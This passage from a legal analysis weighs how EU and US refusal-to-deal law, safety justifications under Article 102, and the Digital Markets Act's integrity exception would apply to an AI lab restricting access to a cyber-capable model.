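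The authority need not define the exact market where the harm occurs, which helps when products are new, but it must still define the market in which the firm is allegedly dominant. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) notes that nobody asked the Court to examine Google's dominance. The AGCM had relied on Google's dominance in smartphone operating systems, which the Commission had established in 2018. No authority has found an AI lab dominant, so an authority would have to prove dominance from scratch.

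### Which reasons the Court allowed

The lack of a template for charging apps did not by itself justify Google's refusal. The Court accepted that a dominant firm may refuse to build a template if giving the app access would compromise the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or if other technical reasons make access impossible. Otherwise the firm must build it within a reasonable time, which depends on the technical difficulty, any shortage of staff, outside constraints such as regulation, and the needs of the firm that asked. The dominant firm may charge a fair price that covers the real cost and leaves it an appropriate profit.

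The authority bears the burden of proving the abuse. The dominant firm must then raise any objective justification and support it with arguments and evidence. If it does, the authority has to show that the justification is unconvincing. The authority should consider the reasons the firm gave its rival when it refused access. If the firm never replied, that may suggest it had no good reason. A lab would therefore be wise to record its reasons for closing a model, and explain them to its customers, before anyone complains.

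In Italy, the AGCM rejected Google's safety argument on the facts. It reasoned that an app's danger to a driver depends on how the driver operates it, and that booking a charging point need not take more attention than choosing an album. Google Maps already offered search and navigation on the same screen, so Google could overcome any safety problem that JuicePass's extra functions raised. Google could also limit distraction through its templates, custom apps that it checked individually, or a voice-only system.

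Google's conduct made its safety explanation harder to believe. It first mentioned safety in its fourth refusal, and even then it knowingly left out that Kakao, an outside navigation app, already ran on Android Auto in South Korea. When Enel then asked how it could test JuicePass against Google's safety standards, Google did not take up the request. Google also argued that drivers could park for a minute to make a booking, which the AGCM dismissed as a pretext. A Google employee had explained the refusal internally as "a publishing policy".

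The Council of State upheld the finding of abuse on 29 October 2025. According to Fahraeus and Preti, it dealt with objective justification only briefly. It found Google's reasons unconvincing and relied on an internal document suggesting that the refusal was a policy choice rather than a security decision. It also told the AGCM to recalculate the fine because, according to Conventus Law, the infringement had ended on 5 April 2021, when Google issued the final template, and the AGCM had not adequately justified the sales figure used to calculate the fine.

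Android Auto is therefore a useful precedent on how to check a safety claim, but weak evidence of how a court would treat a serious one. Arden could point to a real break-in and show that Kestrel receives attack code that users of Arden Guard never see, whereas Google struggled to name any danger that its own app did not also pose.

### The objection about investment

Fahraeus and Preti accept a looser rule for digital platforms but think the judgment could discourage investment in them. They argue that in earlier cases that did not apply *Bronner*, the dominant firm had already given the complaining rival some access, and the dispute was about the terms of that access. Google had never given Enel access to Android Auto. A company that takes a large risk to build a platform may now have to share it with competitors it never chose to admit, even if they could do business without it.

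They also find it unclear which platforms the Court meant. Apple's first iPhone, in 2007, ran no outside apps, and Amazon sold goods for years before it opened its marketplace to other sellers. Almost every successful platform eventually relies on outsiders. If giving outsiders any access is enough to remove the protection of *Bronner*, very few platforms will keep it.

For an AI lab, the objection is strongest before a model's release. A lab that uses a new model only in its own products keeps the protection of *Bronner*, but it may lose that protection if it lets ten outsiders try the model. The rule could therefore discourage limited trials with outside users, which help a lab learn before a wide release how people might misuse a model.

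The objection is weaker once a lab sells its model through a public API. The lab trained the model expecting outsiders to pay for it, and another customer paying a fair price adds to its return. The lab may still lose profits on its own competing product, but any effective duty to deal causes some loss of that kind.

In practice, the Italian courts still considered indispensability. When the Council of State assessed the harm to Enel, it noted that drivers could use the alternatives to Android Auto only while parked, and treated access as indispensable. Fahraeus and Preti approve of considering alternatives at this stage, but doubt that Enel lacked them, given its growth. An AI lab could make a similar argument whenever its rivals can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

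### The narrower American duty

American courts give the concern about investment more weight. The leading case in which a refused rival won is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Aspen Highlands. It ended the arrangement after Highlands rejected a much smaller share of the revenue. It then refused to sell its own lift tickets to Highlands, even at the full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had turned away paying customers without a convincing business reason.

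In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described that ruling as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A customer of AT&T had complained that Verizon, the local telephone monopolist, was slow to connect rivals to its network. Verizon dealt with those rivals only because a 1996 statute required it to, and the network services they wanted were not sold to the public. The Court warned that compulsory sharing can weaken the incentive to invest, help competitors collude, and require judges to set prices and terms, which they are badly placed to do.

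*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) is closer to a dispute over an API. In 1994 Microsoft gave outside developers a test version of Windows 95, including interfaces that Novell wanted to use in its word processor, WordPerfect. A few months later Microsoft withdrew its support for those interfaces. Bill Gates had written that waiting to publish them would give Microsoft's Office programs a real advantage. Novell said the change delayed WordPerfect until long after Windows 95 went on sale.

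The federal appeals court in Denver nevertheless ruled for Microsoft. It required Novell to show that the two companies had dealt with each other voluntarily, and presumably at a profit, and that Microsoft had given up short-term profits in a way that made sense only as a means of harming competition. Novell did not prove that sacrifice. Microsoft may have lost some Windows sales, but the court considered the whole company's profits, and helping Office was profitable from the start.

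*New York v. Meta* (2023) concerned the interfaces that let outside apps connect to Facebook, for example to help users find their friends. Facebook had barred apps that copied its main functions, and in 2013 it cut off Vine, Twitter's new video app. In December 2020, 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued. The trial judge held that a general policy of refusing access to competitors was lawful. The judge found that cutting off a particular rival that already had access might be unlawful, but that the states had waited too long to sue over those incidents. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of the case. It also rejected the states' argument that the policy was an unlawful condition on developers. That separate theory matters more for contracts that forbid customers to compete.

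### How the two systems would treat an AI lab

Assume now that Arden is dominant, and that under American law it has monopoly power.

If Arden has never released its weights, Kestrel has little chance of obtaining them in either system. A European court would probably apply *Bronner*, because Arden has kept the weights for its own use and offered outsiders only an API. Kestrel could run its business through that API, so the weights are not indispensable. A US court applying *Trinko* is very unlikely to impose a duty to start sharing the weights, because Arden has never voluntarily shared them with anyone.

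A model that Arden has shown only to selected partners is harder to classify. Google argued that Android Auto was closed even though the Android operating system was open. The Council of State rejected that argument, partly because Kakao already had access. By the same reasoning, a programme like Project Glasswing might show that a lab built its model for outsiders. The lab could answer that its partners were using the model to check their own systems for flaws, not to build products on it.

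It is also unclear whether a lab that sells its ordinary models to everyone counts as having opened its most dangerous one too. PYMNTS summarises a broad reading of the judgment, under which a firm that deals with third parties in one market cannot rely on the indispensability requirement to defend refusing them in a related market. A court that took this view might disregard the difference between the ordinary models and the dangerous one. That would stretch the Court's reasoning, which depends on why the firm built the particular thing its rival wants.

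If Arden's API is open to the public and Kestrel is a new applicant, European law helps Kestrel considerably. *Bronner* would not protect Arden, and Kestrel could win by showing that the refusal hinders its scanner, even if the scanner would survive on a weaker model. Arden might also have to do some work to make access safe. Clifford Chance points out that the Court required Google to supply a template but did not make it redesign its platform. A customer vetting process looks more like a template than a new product, so a court could plausibly order Arden to create one.

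In the United States, that applicant would probably lose. It had no earlier dealings with Arden, which *Novell* requires, and *New York v. Meta* allows a company to refuse competitors as a general policy. The applicant could still distinguish its case from *Trinko* by pointing out that Arden sells the same service to everyone else at a public price.

Kestrel's position is strongest if it has used the API for years and Arden then withdraws it. In Europe, the earlier access would help show that Arden built the service for outsiders, and the WhatsApp order provisionally relied on similar reasoning. Cutting off only Kestrel would make a safety explanation harder to believe, but it would also do less damage to competition as a whole, because thirty-nine other firms would still have the model and hospitals could still choose among many scanners. Fahraeus and Preti note that the courts have not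 settled whether harm to the firm seeking access is enough or whether the whole market must suffer.

In the United States, the earlier dealings would meet the first requirement in *Novell*, and the case would depend on whether Arden sacrificed profits. Suppose again that closing the API to all forty firms earns Arden more from Arden Guard than it loses in fees. If Arden earns the extra profit in the same year, it has sacrificed nothing, and the claim fails. If the hospitals are tied to their current scanners for two years, Arden loses money first, and a court could infer that it accepted the loss to weaken its rivals. The American test can therefore be most lenient when shutting out rivals is immediately profitable. Even if Arden loses money first, it could answer that it accepted the loss to prevent another break-in.

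## Safety as a defence for dominant firms in Europe

A dominant firm that has harmed competition by refusing access can still avoid liability under Article 102 if it proves an objective justification. If Arden were dominant and withdrew its API from Kestrel, its evidence about the break-in at the water utility would matter most in proving that justification. Dominant firms have offered safety or security as a justification since the 1980s, with very little success. But they have lost for different reasons, and some of those reasons would not apply to a lab with evidence as good as Arden's.

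### What the firm has to prove

The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 102 in August 2024 and adopted the final version on 3 September 2026. It then withdrew its 2009 guidance, the source of the 40% and two-year benchmarks for dominance, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes that the new guidelines bind only the Commission. National courts and authorities may still follow them.

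The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) recognise two kinds of justification. A firm can show that its conduct was objectively necessary, or that the conduct produced efficiencies that made up for the harm to competition. Safety claims usually fall under objective necessity, which a firm can establish in four steps:

1. The aim is legitimate. This requirement goes back to *CBEM* (1985), a case about television advertising. A firm may protect the security of its own services, as the Court of Justice accepted in the Android Auto case. It may also pursue a public interest such as product safety or network safety, if that interest is "genuine and objectively defined". The Commission accepts aims set by legislation, by soft law (official guidance that is not binding) or by impartial standard-setting.
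2. The measure serves the aim. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a practice with no relation to its claimed benefits cannot be justified by them. The Commission cites that ruling for efficiencies, but a measure that does nothing for safety cannot be necessary for safety either.
3. No measure less restrictive of competition would achieve the same aim. The Commission takes this from *Servizio Elettrico Nazionale* (2022), a case about an Italian electricity supplier.
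4. The harm to competition is proportionate to the aim, which the Commission takes from the same judgment.

The third and fourth steps can give different answers. Suppose again that intruders break into 100 systems a year while Arden's model is closed and would break into 130 if it were open to everyone, and that vetted access would lead to 103 break-ins. Closure then prevents thirty break-ins compared with open access, but only three compared with vetted access. Arden could still pass the third step by arguing that nothing short of closure gets the number down to 100. At the fourth step, it would have to persuade the Commission that preventing three break-ins justifies shutting out forty competitors. If those competitors' scanners would have prevented more than three break-ins, closure does not serve its aim of reducing them.

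The firm bears the burden of proof, partly because it has the best access to the evidence. The European Commission will not accept claims that are vague, theoretical or based only on the firm's commercial interests. It cites *AstraZeneca* (2010), in which the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, did not believe a drug company's explanation because no internal document supported it and the company had behaved differently in different countries.

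The efficiency defence suits a safety claim less well. The firm must show that the benefits are real, that they offset the harm to consumers in the affected markets, that the conduct is necessary to achieve them, and that effective competition survives. Arden might argue that hospitals that buy scanners benefit from there being fewer attackers. The water utility bought neither a scanner nor the model, so its safety is hard to count as a benefit to consumers in those markets. If closing the model removed every serious competitor to Arden Guard, the defence would fail even if the closure prevented many attacks.

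### A firm that polices its competitors' products

The best-known safety case is *Hilti* (1991). Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, made nail guns for construction work, the cartridges that fire them, and the nails. Two British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails for Hilti's guns. Hilti made it hard to buy its cartridges without its nails, for example by cutting discounts for customers who tried to buy cartridges alone, and it refused to honour guarantees on guns used with other companies' nails. In 1987 the Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro).

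Hilti said it was protecting users from unsafe and unreliable nails, but the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected this defence. British law already punished the sale of dangerous products, public authorities enforced it, and Hilti had never asked them to act against its competitors' nails. The court held that, in those circumstances, it was not a dominant firm's role to eliminate products that it regarded, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous or inferior. The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

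The words "rightly or wrongly" make *Hilti* a strict precedent. Better evidence about the nails would not have changed the outcome, because the court objected to Hilti making the decision itself. A dominant firm has a financial interest in finding its competitors' products unsafe, whereas a public authority has no such interest and competitors can challenge its decision.

In *Tetra Pak* (1994), the same court extended this reasoning. Tetra Pak sold machines for filling drinks cartons and, citing public health, required customers to use only its own cartons in them. The court ruled that manufacturers could not decide for themselves that the public interest required a machine and its cartons to form an inseparable system. Where no general and binding standards existed, any independent company was free to make cartons for the machines.

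### A restriction that reaches beyond the firm's own product

In the Google Android case, the defence failed mainly because the restriction went further than its justification required. Google publishes the source code of its Android operating system, and anyone can alter it to make a new system, called a fork. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store and search app had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising that every Android device they sold would meet Google's compatibility standard, including devices that carried none of Google's apps. A company that sold one phone with an incompatible fork risked losing Google's apps on all its other phones. When Amazon tried to find manufacturers for devices running its fork, Fire OS, six of the largest turned it down, saying they feared breaching the agreement.

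The Commission found an abuse in 2018. In 2022 the General Court upheld that finding, along with most of the rest of the decision, and set Google's total fine at €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) summarises why the General Court rejected Google's four justifications:

- Google said it needed to keep Android devices compatible and that fragmentation threatened Android's survival. The General Court found that compatibility among devices with Google's apps was irrelevant, since the Commission had objected only to the rules for devices without them. The threat to Android's survival could not justify closing the whole market to forks, given how powerful Android was.
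- Google said that bad forks would damage its reputation. The General Court suggested that Google could use trade marks to keep the names "Google" and "Android" off those devices, which would restrict competition less. Google said this would not be enough but gave no detailed evidence.
- Google said that competitors should not profit from its technology for free. The General Court answered that this followed from Google's own choice to publish the code.
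- Google said the Commission should have weighed the benefits of compatibility against the harm. The General Court saw no need to, because Google could keep its own system compatible without excluding forks from the market.

Security played very little part in the case. According to the Court of Justice, Google relied on compatibility, integrity, quality and reputation, and neither court ruled on a separate claim that forks were insecure. The case is therefore poor evidence of how European courts would treat a proven security risk.

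On 2 July 2026, the Court of Justice rejected as inadmissible Google's argument that the General Court had weighed its justifications incorrectly, so it did not decide whether Google was right. The Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law, and Google was disputing the facts. Google alleged in passing that the General Court had distorted the evidence about trade marks, but did not show it. The European Commission cites these paragraphs of the judgment in support of its proportionality test, although the Court of Justice did not assess proportionality in them.

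The Commission never disputed that Google could set compatibility rules for devices that carried Google's own apps. By analogy, Arden could probably require its customers to secure the computers they use to access its model. But it would struggle to justify forbidding them to sell scanners built on another lab's model, even if it thought that model was dangerous.

### Security claims tested on evidence

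Apple has twice defended a closed system mainly on security grounds. The first case concerned the chip used for iPhone payments at shop terminals. Apple allowed only its own service, Apple Pay, to use the chip for these payments, so banks and payment companies could not offer competing tap-to-pay apps. Apple said opening the chip would be a security risk. In May 2022 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Apple had abused a dominant position, and said its investigation had found no evidence of a higher security risk.

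Apple then offered commitments, which the Commission made binding on 11 July 2024 for ten years. Apple has to give competing payment apps free access to the chip in Europe through a method that does not depend on the secure hardware that Apple Pay uses. It must use fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria to decide which developers qualify. A monitoring trustee checks that Apple complies, and developers can take disputes to independent experts. Apple first proposed to admit only licensed payment companies or developers under contract with one, but dropped that condition after competitors and others commented on the offer.

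The case ended in commitments, so the Commission never made a final finding about Apple's security claim. But the outcome shows that a company can open a sensitive interface and still screen who uses it. For a lab, the equivalent would be vetted access with published criteria and an outside body to hear complaints from firms such as Kestrel.

In the second case, which went to trial in London, Rachael Kent, an academic, sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million UK users of its devices. Apple allowed iPhone and iPad users to get apps only from its App Store, and required developers to use its payment system for digital purchases. In October 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal held in *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025) that Apple had abused a dominant position by shutting out other stores and payment services and by charging excessive commission.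 The Tribunal applied UK competition law and, for the period up to the end of 2020, Article 102. Its rulings do not bind EU courts, but it examined the security evidence in unusual detail.

Apple argued that other app stores would have less reason to protect users and would lack its data and knowledge of the operating system. It pointed to Google's Play Store, where one security company had counted 25,647 blacklisted apps in 2019. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, compared the system to a wall, where even a small gap lets attackers in. Kent replied that Android's worse record had other causes. For example, Google did not require developers to verify their identities on the Play Store until 2023, whereas Apple had always required this.

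The Tribunal had to compare Apple's closed store with what would have replaced it. Kent's lawyers first proposed a scenario in which competing stores reviewed their own apps. During the trial they proposed another, in which Apple would still review every app, wherever users downloaded it, and could still disable any app that proved malicious. Federighi accepted in cross-examination that this was possible in principle and that Apple would probably do it.

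His answer seriously damaged Apple's case. Apple could now claim only that it would lose some information after an app's release, such as user reviews, complaints and payment records, and that removing bad apps would take longer. The Tribunal thought this a marginal problem. Apple could agree with other stores to share data, and its own review already missed some malicious apps, so the existing system was not completely safe either.

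The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that the restrictions contributed to security and that many users might value this. But those users could stay with Apple's store after other stores opened, while people who cared more about price could go elsewhere. Some of those who left might be harmed, perhaps without having understood the risk. Citing *Hilti* and *Tetra Pak*, the Tribunal said that it was not Apple's role to protect them "at the cost of competition". It treated payments similarly, because payment companies already had to meet an industry-wide security standard.

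The Tribunal also found almost no internal documents linking the restrictions to the security benefits Apple claimed, and reasoned that a company with such an important objective would have written about it at length. Regulators in the EU, the Netherlands and South Korea had opened parts of Apple's system, which gave the Tribunal some further reassurance in its conclusion. It rejected the efficiency defence as well, because the restrictions had removed all competition in the markets concerned. It said the defence would have failed anyway, because Apple's economist had measured how much users valued security in general but not how much of it the restrictions provided.

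Apple is trying to appeal. The Tribunal refused permission in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions* (2025). The following month, Apple asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the ruling, which MacRumors' *Apple Appeals $1.8 Billion UK Antitrust Ruling Over App Store Fees* (2025) valued at £1.5 billion. Zekaria's *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling* (2026) reported in March that the Court of Appeal would consider permission and, if granted, the appeal itself at a single hearing. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

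Much of the Tribunal's method would apply to an AI case. Kestrel's lawyers could ask Arden's engineers whether identity checks, monitoring and secure logins were workable. After an admission like Federighi's, Arden could justify the closure only by the small extra protection it gives. The lawyers could also ask for every internal message about the closure. Arden's defence would be weak if its sales staff had written a lot about scanners while its engineers had written little about attacks.

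The Tribunal's point about user choice would not apply to Arden. An iPhone owner who wants Apple's protection can keep it by staying with the App Store, but the water utility cannot protect itself by declining to use Arden's model. The Tribunal's tolerance of occasional failures would also be harder to apply. A malicious app that gets through review may rob some of the people who install it, but one intruder who gets through Arden's checks could shut down a town's water supply. A court could therefore reasonably let Arden insist on a lower failure rate than Apple.

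### Meta's reasons for excluding chatbots from WhatsApp

Meta gave reasons other than safety when it barred competing AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. It said it had designed the interface for customer service and business updates, and that chatbots sent so many messages that they strained its systems. It also said people could reach the assistants in other ways, such as through app stores and search engines.

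Strain on a system can be a legitimate reason for restricting access to it. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a dominant firm may need to maintain the performance of its product. It is harder for Meta to show that it needed to exclude the assistants, because it could have dealt with heavy traffic by limiting the number of messages or charging enough to cover the cost of carrying them. Meta's later decision to readmit the assistants for a fee also suggests that its systems could cope with them.

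To issue its interim order against Meta, the Commission only had to find a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. It has therefore not yet had to address Meta's explanation as fully as it would in a final decision, which it appears not to have issued by early December. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban in Italy.

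A lab could also say that it has too little computing power to serve everyone. The same objection would apply, because a lab facing a shortage should normally ration access on equal terms rather than cut off its competitors first.

### Dangers that no authority controls

The court in *Hilti* assumed that someone other than the dominant firm could deal with the danger. An AI lab could reply that no public authority is yet able to decide who may safely use a model that can break into computers, and that if the lab doesn't act, nobody will. The judgment gives this argument some support, because the court said "in those circumstances" after describing British product-safety laws and the authorities that enforced them. Its ruling might therefore not extend to a danger that no law covers.

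Apple made much the same argument in *Kent*. It accepted that dominant firms should normally leave public protection to regulators, but said there should be an exception when no regulator was likely to act. The Competition Appeal Tribunal disagreed, holding that a dominant firm may protect its customers from something inherently harmful in the product, but that protecting the public at large falls outside the defence. Taken literally, that would prevent Arden from relying on the water utility's safety at all.

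*Tetra Pak* does not help a lab either. There were no binding standards in that case, so independent carton makers were free to sell. The lack of standards did not entitle the dominant firm to write its own. The European Commission now repeats the rule from *Hilti* without mentioning whether an authority is available to act.

Still, the older cases differ from Arden's because Hilti and Tetra Pak objected to other companies' products. Arden would be refusing to supply its own product because people could use it to cause harm, much as a chemical company might refuse to sell an explosive to a buyer it cannot identify. The Tribunal's exception for harm inherent in the product may cover this, although the Tribunal had customers in mind. A court that forced Arden to sell would make it contribute to the danger, which Hilti was not asked to do.

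This distinction protects only some of a lab's restrictions. If Arden cuts off Kestrel because intruders could steal Kestrel's login, the danger comes from Arden's own model. If Arden does so because it considers Kestrel's scanner badly made, it is doing what Hilti did. A ban on distillation is closer to *Hilti* when the lab's reason is that the resulting models would lack proper safeguards, because those models would be other companies' products.

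The Commission's guidelines also give firms more room than *Kent* does to justify their conduct as protecting the public. They list network safety and "other public interest considerations" among the aims a firm may pursue, provided the aim has an objective source. The Tribunal relied partly on the 2009 guidance, which the Commission has since withdrawn, although *Hilti* and *Tetra Pak* remain good law. In the EU, Arden could therefore probably rely on the utility's safety as a legitimate aim, and the dispute would then be about necessity and proportionality.

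A dominant lab could point to the EU's AI Act as an objective basis for a safety defence. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice published under it in July 2025 lists cyberattacks among those risks and gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Unlike Hilti, a lab that follows the code is carrying out a public policy.

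The same law weakens any claim that no authority exists, because the Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and a lab that discovers a serious danger can take its evidence there. Hilti's failure to approach the authorities counted heavily against it, and a lab that closed its model for a year without consulting the AI Office would invite the same criticism. A general duty to reduce risk also doesn't require a lab to exclude everyone. One example in the code mentions vetted users, which supports vetting Kestrel more than cutting it off.

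*Hilti* therefore seems a weak objection to an emergency closure but a strong one to a long closure. In the first days after the break-in, no authority could have investigated and answered Arden, and waiting might have let the intruder strike again. After several months, Arden would have had time to report what happened, test better checks and propose terms for its customers' return. If it had done none of these, a court would have good reason to suspect that it preferred to make the decision itself. No court has yet drawn this distinction for an AI lab.

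A lab that reopens access through vetting has to be careful about who sets the rules. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice considered the rules of FIFA and UEFA, which organise football competitions and also decide whether anyone else may do so. The European Commission draws from the case the general principle that a dominant firm's rules are harmful by their nature, and almost impossible to justify, when the firm has such a conflict of interest and can shut out competitors at its discretion, without transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory criteria.

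A lab that also sells a scanner has a conflict of interest similar to FIFA's when it decides whether another company's scanner is safe enough to use its model. But a court might refuse to extend the principle to labs, because a lab that approves customers for its own model is not a governing body like FIFA. Anthropic's detailed published criteria for its cyber programme would help it under this test, but its right to withdraw access at its sole discretion would not. A dominant lab could reduce the risk by giving reasons for each refusal and letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

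## The integrity exception in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to open certain features to competitors, without any proof of dominance or harm to competition. Safety matters only under an exception for the "integrity" of the gatekeeper's system, and the scope of that exception depends on what "integrity" means. The Commission interpreted the word narrowly in its March 2025 decisions on Apple and noticeably more broadly in its July 2026 decisions on Google, where the competitors were AI assistants.

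### The duty and its limits

Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to let people install and properly use other companies' apps and app stores on its operating system. Under Article 6(7), if the gatekeeper's own products can use a device feature through the operating system, such as a wireless chip or a way to wake the phone by voice, makers of competing products must get effective access to the same feature free of charge. The Act calls this interoperability. The access can work differently as long as it works equally well. *Biting into better interoperability?* (2025), from the competition-law blog Wavesblog, gives slower data transfer as an example of access that would fall short.

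Both articles let the gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system. Under Article 6(7), the gatekeeper's measures must be strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025). The first two limits resemble the last two steps of an objective justification under Article 102. In *Balancing Security and Fair Competition*, the campaign group Open Web Advocacy interprets the third as putting the burden of proof on the gatekeeper.

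Suppose a competitor's assistant can crash a phone by sending faulty commands to its microphone chip. The phone maker could filter out faulty commands or block all outside assistants. If the filter works, the block isn't strictly necessary. If the filter delays every voice command to an outside assistant by three seconds and the crashes are very rare, the filter may be necessary but disproportionate. If the phone maker has no crash reports or test results, it hasn't justified either measure.

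Article 6(4) also contains a second exception, which allows measures and settings that help users protect their security against third-party apps, as long as they are not switched on by default. The legislators included no such security exception in Article 6(7), although they could have used the same wording, which supports a narrow reading of "integrity" there.

Article 10 of the Act addresses dangers to the general public, which neither exception was written for. It lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public health or public security. A gatekeeper can request an exemption, but the Commission decides whether to grant it.

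### Specification decisions

The Commission can turn these general duties into detailed instructions by issuing a specification decision. It must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within three months of opening proceedings, publish a summary and its proposed measures for comment, and finish within six months. The decision is binding, but it doesn't find that the gatekeeper has broken the law and it carries no fine. If the gatekeeper fails to comply, the Commission can open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

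Much of the Act's appeal is its speed. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, contrasts the Act with case-by-case antitrust enforcement, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. But with a six-month deadline, the Commission has to settle difficult security questions quickly, and mostly on evidence from the gatekeeper and its competitors.

### The Apple decisions

The Commission adopted two specification decisions on Apple on 19 March 2025. One covers nine features of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, that matter to makers of watches, headphones and other connected devices. At the time, only an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images and let the wearer choose how to reply, and only Apple's devices could pair through a simple prompt when someone held them near the phone. Apple must give other companies' devices the same functions in stages from 2025 to June 2027.

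Some of these features are sensitive. For example, Apple must let other companies' devices obtain the Wi-Fi networks and passwords saved on an iPhone, under the same user controls and permissions as its own devices. During the Commission's consultation on the measures, Apple (2024) warned that companies such as Meta could move people's data to their own servers and use it to build profiles of them. Apple called the security risks of opening sensitive technologies "virtually impossible to mitigate".

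The Commission answered that Article 6(7) protects integrity rather than security or privacy in general. It said the legislators had considered letting gatekeepers rely on cybersecurity and data protection, but had rejected this in favour of integrity alone. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), an article by the competition-law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, quotes the main passages.

On this reading, a competitor's watch threatens the phone's integrity if it crashes the phone, but not if it works perfectly and sends its owner's messages to an advertising company. Sending the messages may break data-protection law, but the owner would have to rely on the data-protection authorities, which usually act after the harm has happened. Apple's concern about this gap is reasonable. But nearly every connected device handles personal data, so if Apple could cite privacy in general, it could find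 a reason to refuse nearly every competitor.

The Commission also refused to let Apple rely on trust. A gatekeeper cannot justify a restriction merely on the ground that other companies are not the gatekeeper, because trust is "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control" and nobody else can verify it. Crofts (2025), in *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’*, sums up the standard as "objective" integrity. Apple could therefore require a headset to encrypt its connection, which an outsider can test, but could not reject the headset on the ground that it thought the maker careless.

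The second decision concerns how developers ask Apple for access to other features. Apple had set up a request form and judged each request itself. Developers couldn't see in advance which features existed, and Apple didn't guarantee an answer or a date. The Commission recognised that such a system suits a company that "may have incentives to refuse, delay, or restrict" access for its competitors. It let Apple keep the system for existing features, since Apple had not designed them with outsiders in mind, but added a long list of conditions.

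The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out how Apple must handle developers' interoperability requests. Apple must decide within 20 working days whether a request is eligible and give reasons for any refusal. The developer can appeal to a review board inside Apple, which has 30 working days to answer. After that, the developer can go to an independent conciliator, whose recommendation is binding only if both sides agree to it. Apple pays the conciliator's costs for small and medium-sized firms. It must also report every refusal to the Commission and keep applicants' confidential information from the teams that build its own products.

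Apple has since tried to change the decisions and the law. In September 2025 the Commission rejected Apple's requests for waivers from the March measures, as Crofts reported in *Apple rails at EU regulator's rejection of interoperability waiver request* (2025). The same month, Apple called for Article 6(7) to be repealed or completely overhauled, and for a general proportionality test in the Act that would make the Commission consider users' safety, security and privacy. Apple would need that test less if the integrity exception already covered those interests.

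A similar dispute is under way over Article 6(4). Apple checks apps that people install from outside its App Store, a process it calls notarisation. *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the freedom of expression group Article 19, asked the Commission to investigate notarisation. The Commission had left that issue open when it began a case on Apple's business terms.

### Opening Android to other AI assistants

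On an Android phone, Google's Gemini assistant can wake when spoken to, read the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, which assistants installed by the user mostly cannot do. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants equal access to 11 features, which the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes one by one. Google may limit five of them to assistants that have passed certification.

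| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Wake at a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Centralised access to apps' data | Search, in one place, data that apps have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions based on the screen, location and so on | Yes |
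| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out set tasks in other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in the background as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use AI models already installed on the phone | No |
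| On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone's hardware | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Access is free, and Google may not limit it to the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must offer competitors that function at the same time.

Users must consent before an assistant can use a feature. The EU's data-protection rules and its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, also still apply. Certification adds to these safeguards. The Commission describes it as an exception for sensitive features, and says Google's conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory and may cover privacy, security and integrity. Google may not add commercial conditions.

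The criteria, as Ribera Martínez quotes them, require the assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software that acts on a person's behalf. They also require the developer to keep up with new kinds of AI vulnerability and have procedures for testing how well its assistant resists them.

Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google, but Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the five features if Google has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm.

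Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and final terms by 1 May. From that day it must accept applications and decide each one within four weeks. Google must release the features with the next major version, Android 18, by 1 August 2027. By 1 August 2028, with Android 19, it must also let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

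A company that applies on the first day should therefore have its answer by the end of May, two months before the deadline for the features. If Google rejects the application, the company has about nine weeks to fix the problem or win an appeal. Otherwise it will miss the launch, while Gemini already has all five functions.

### Google's objection

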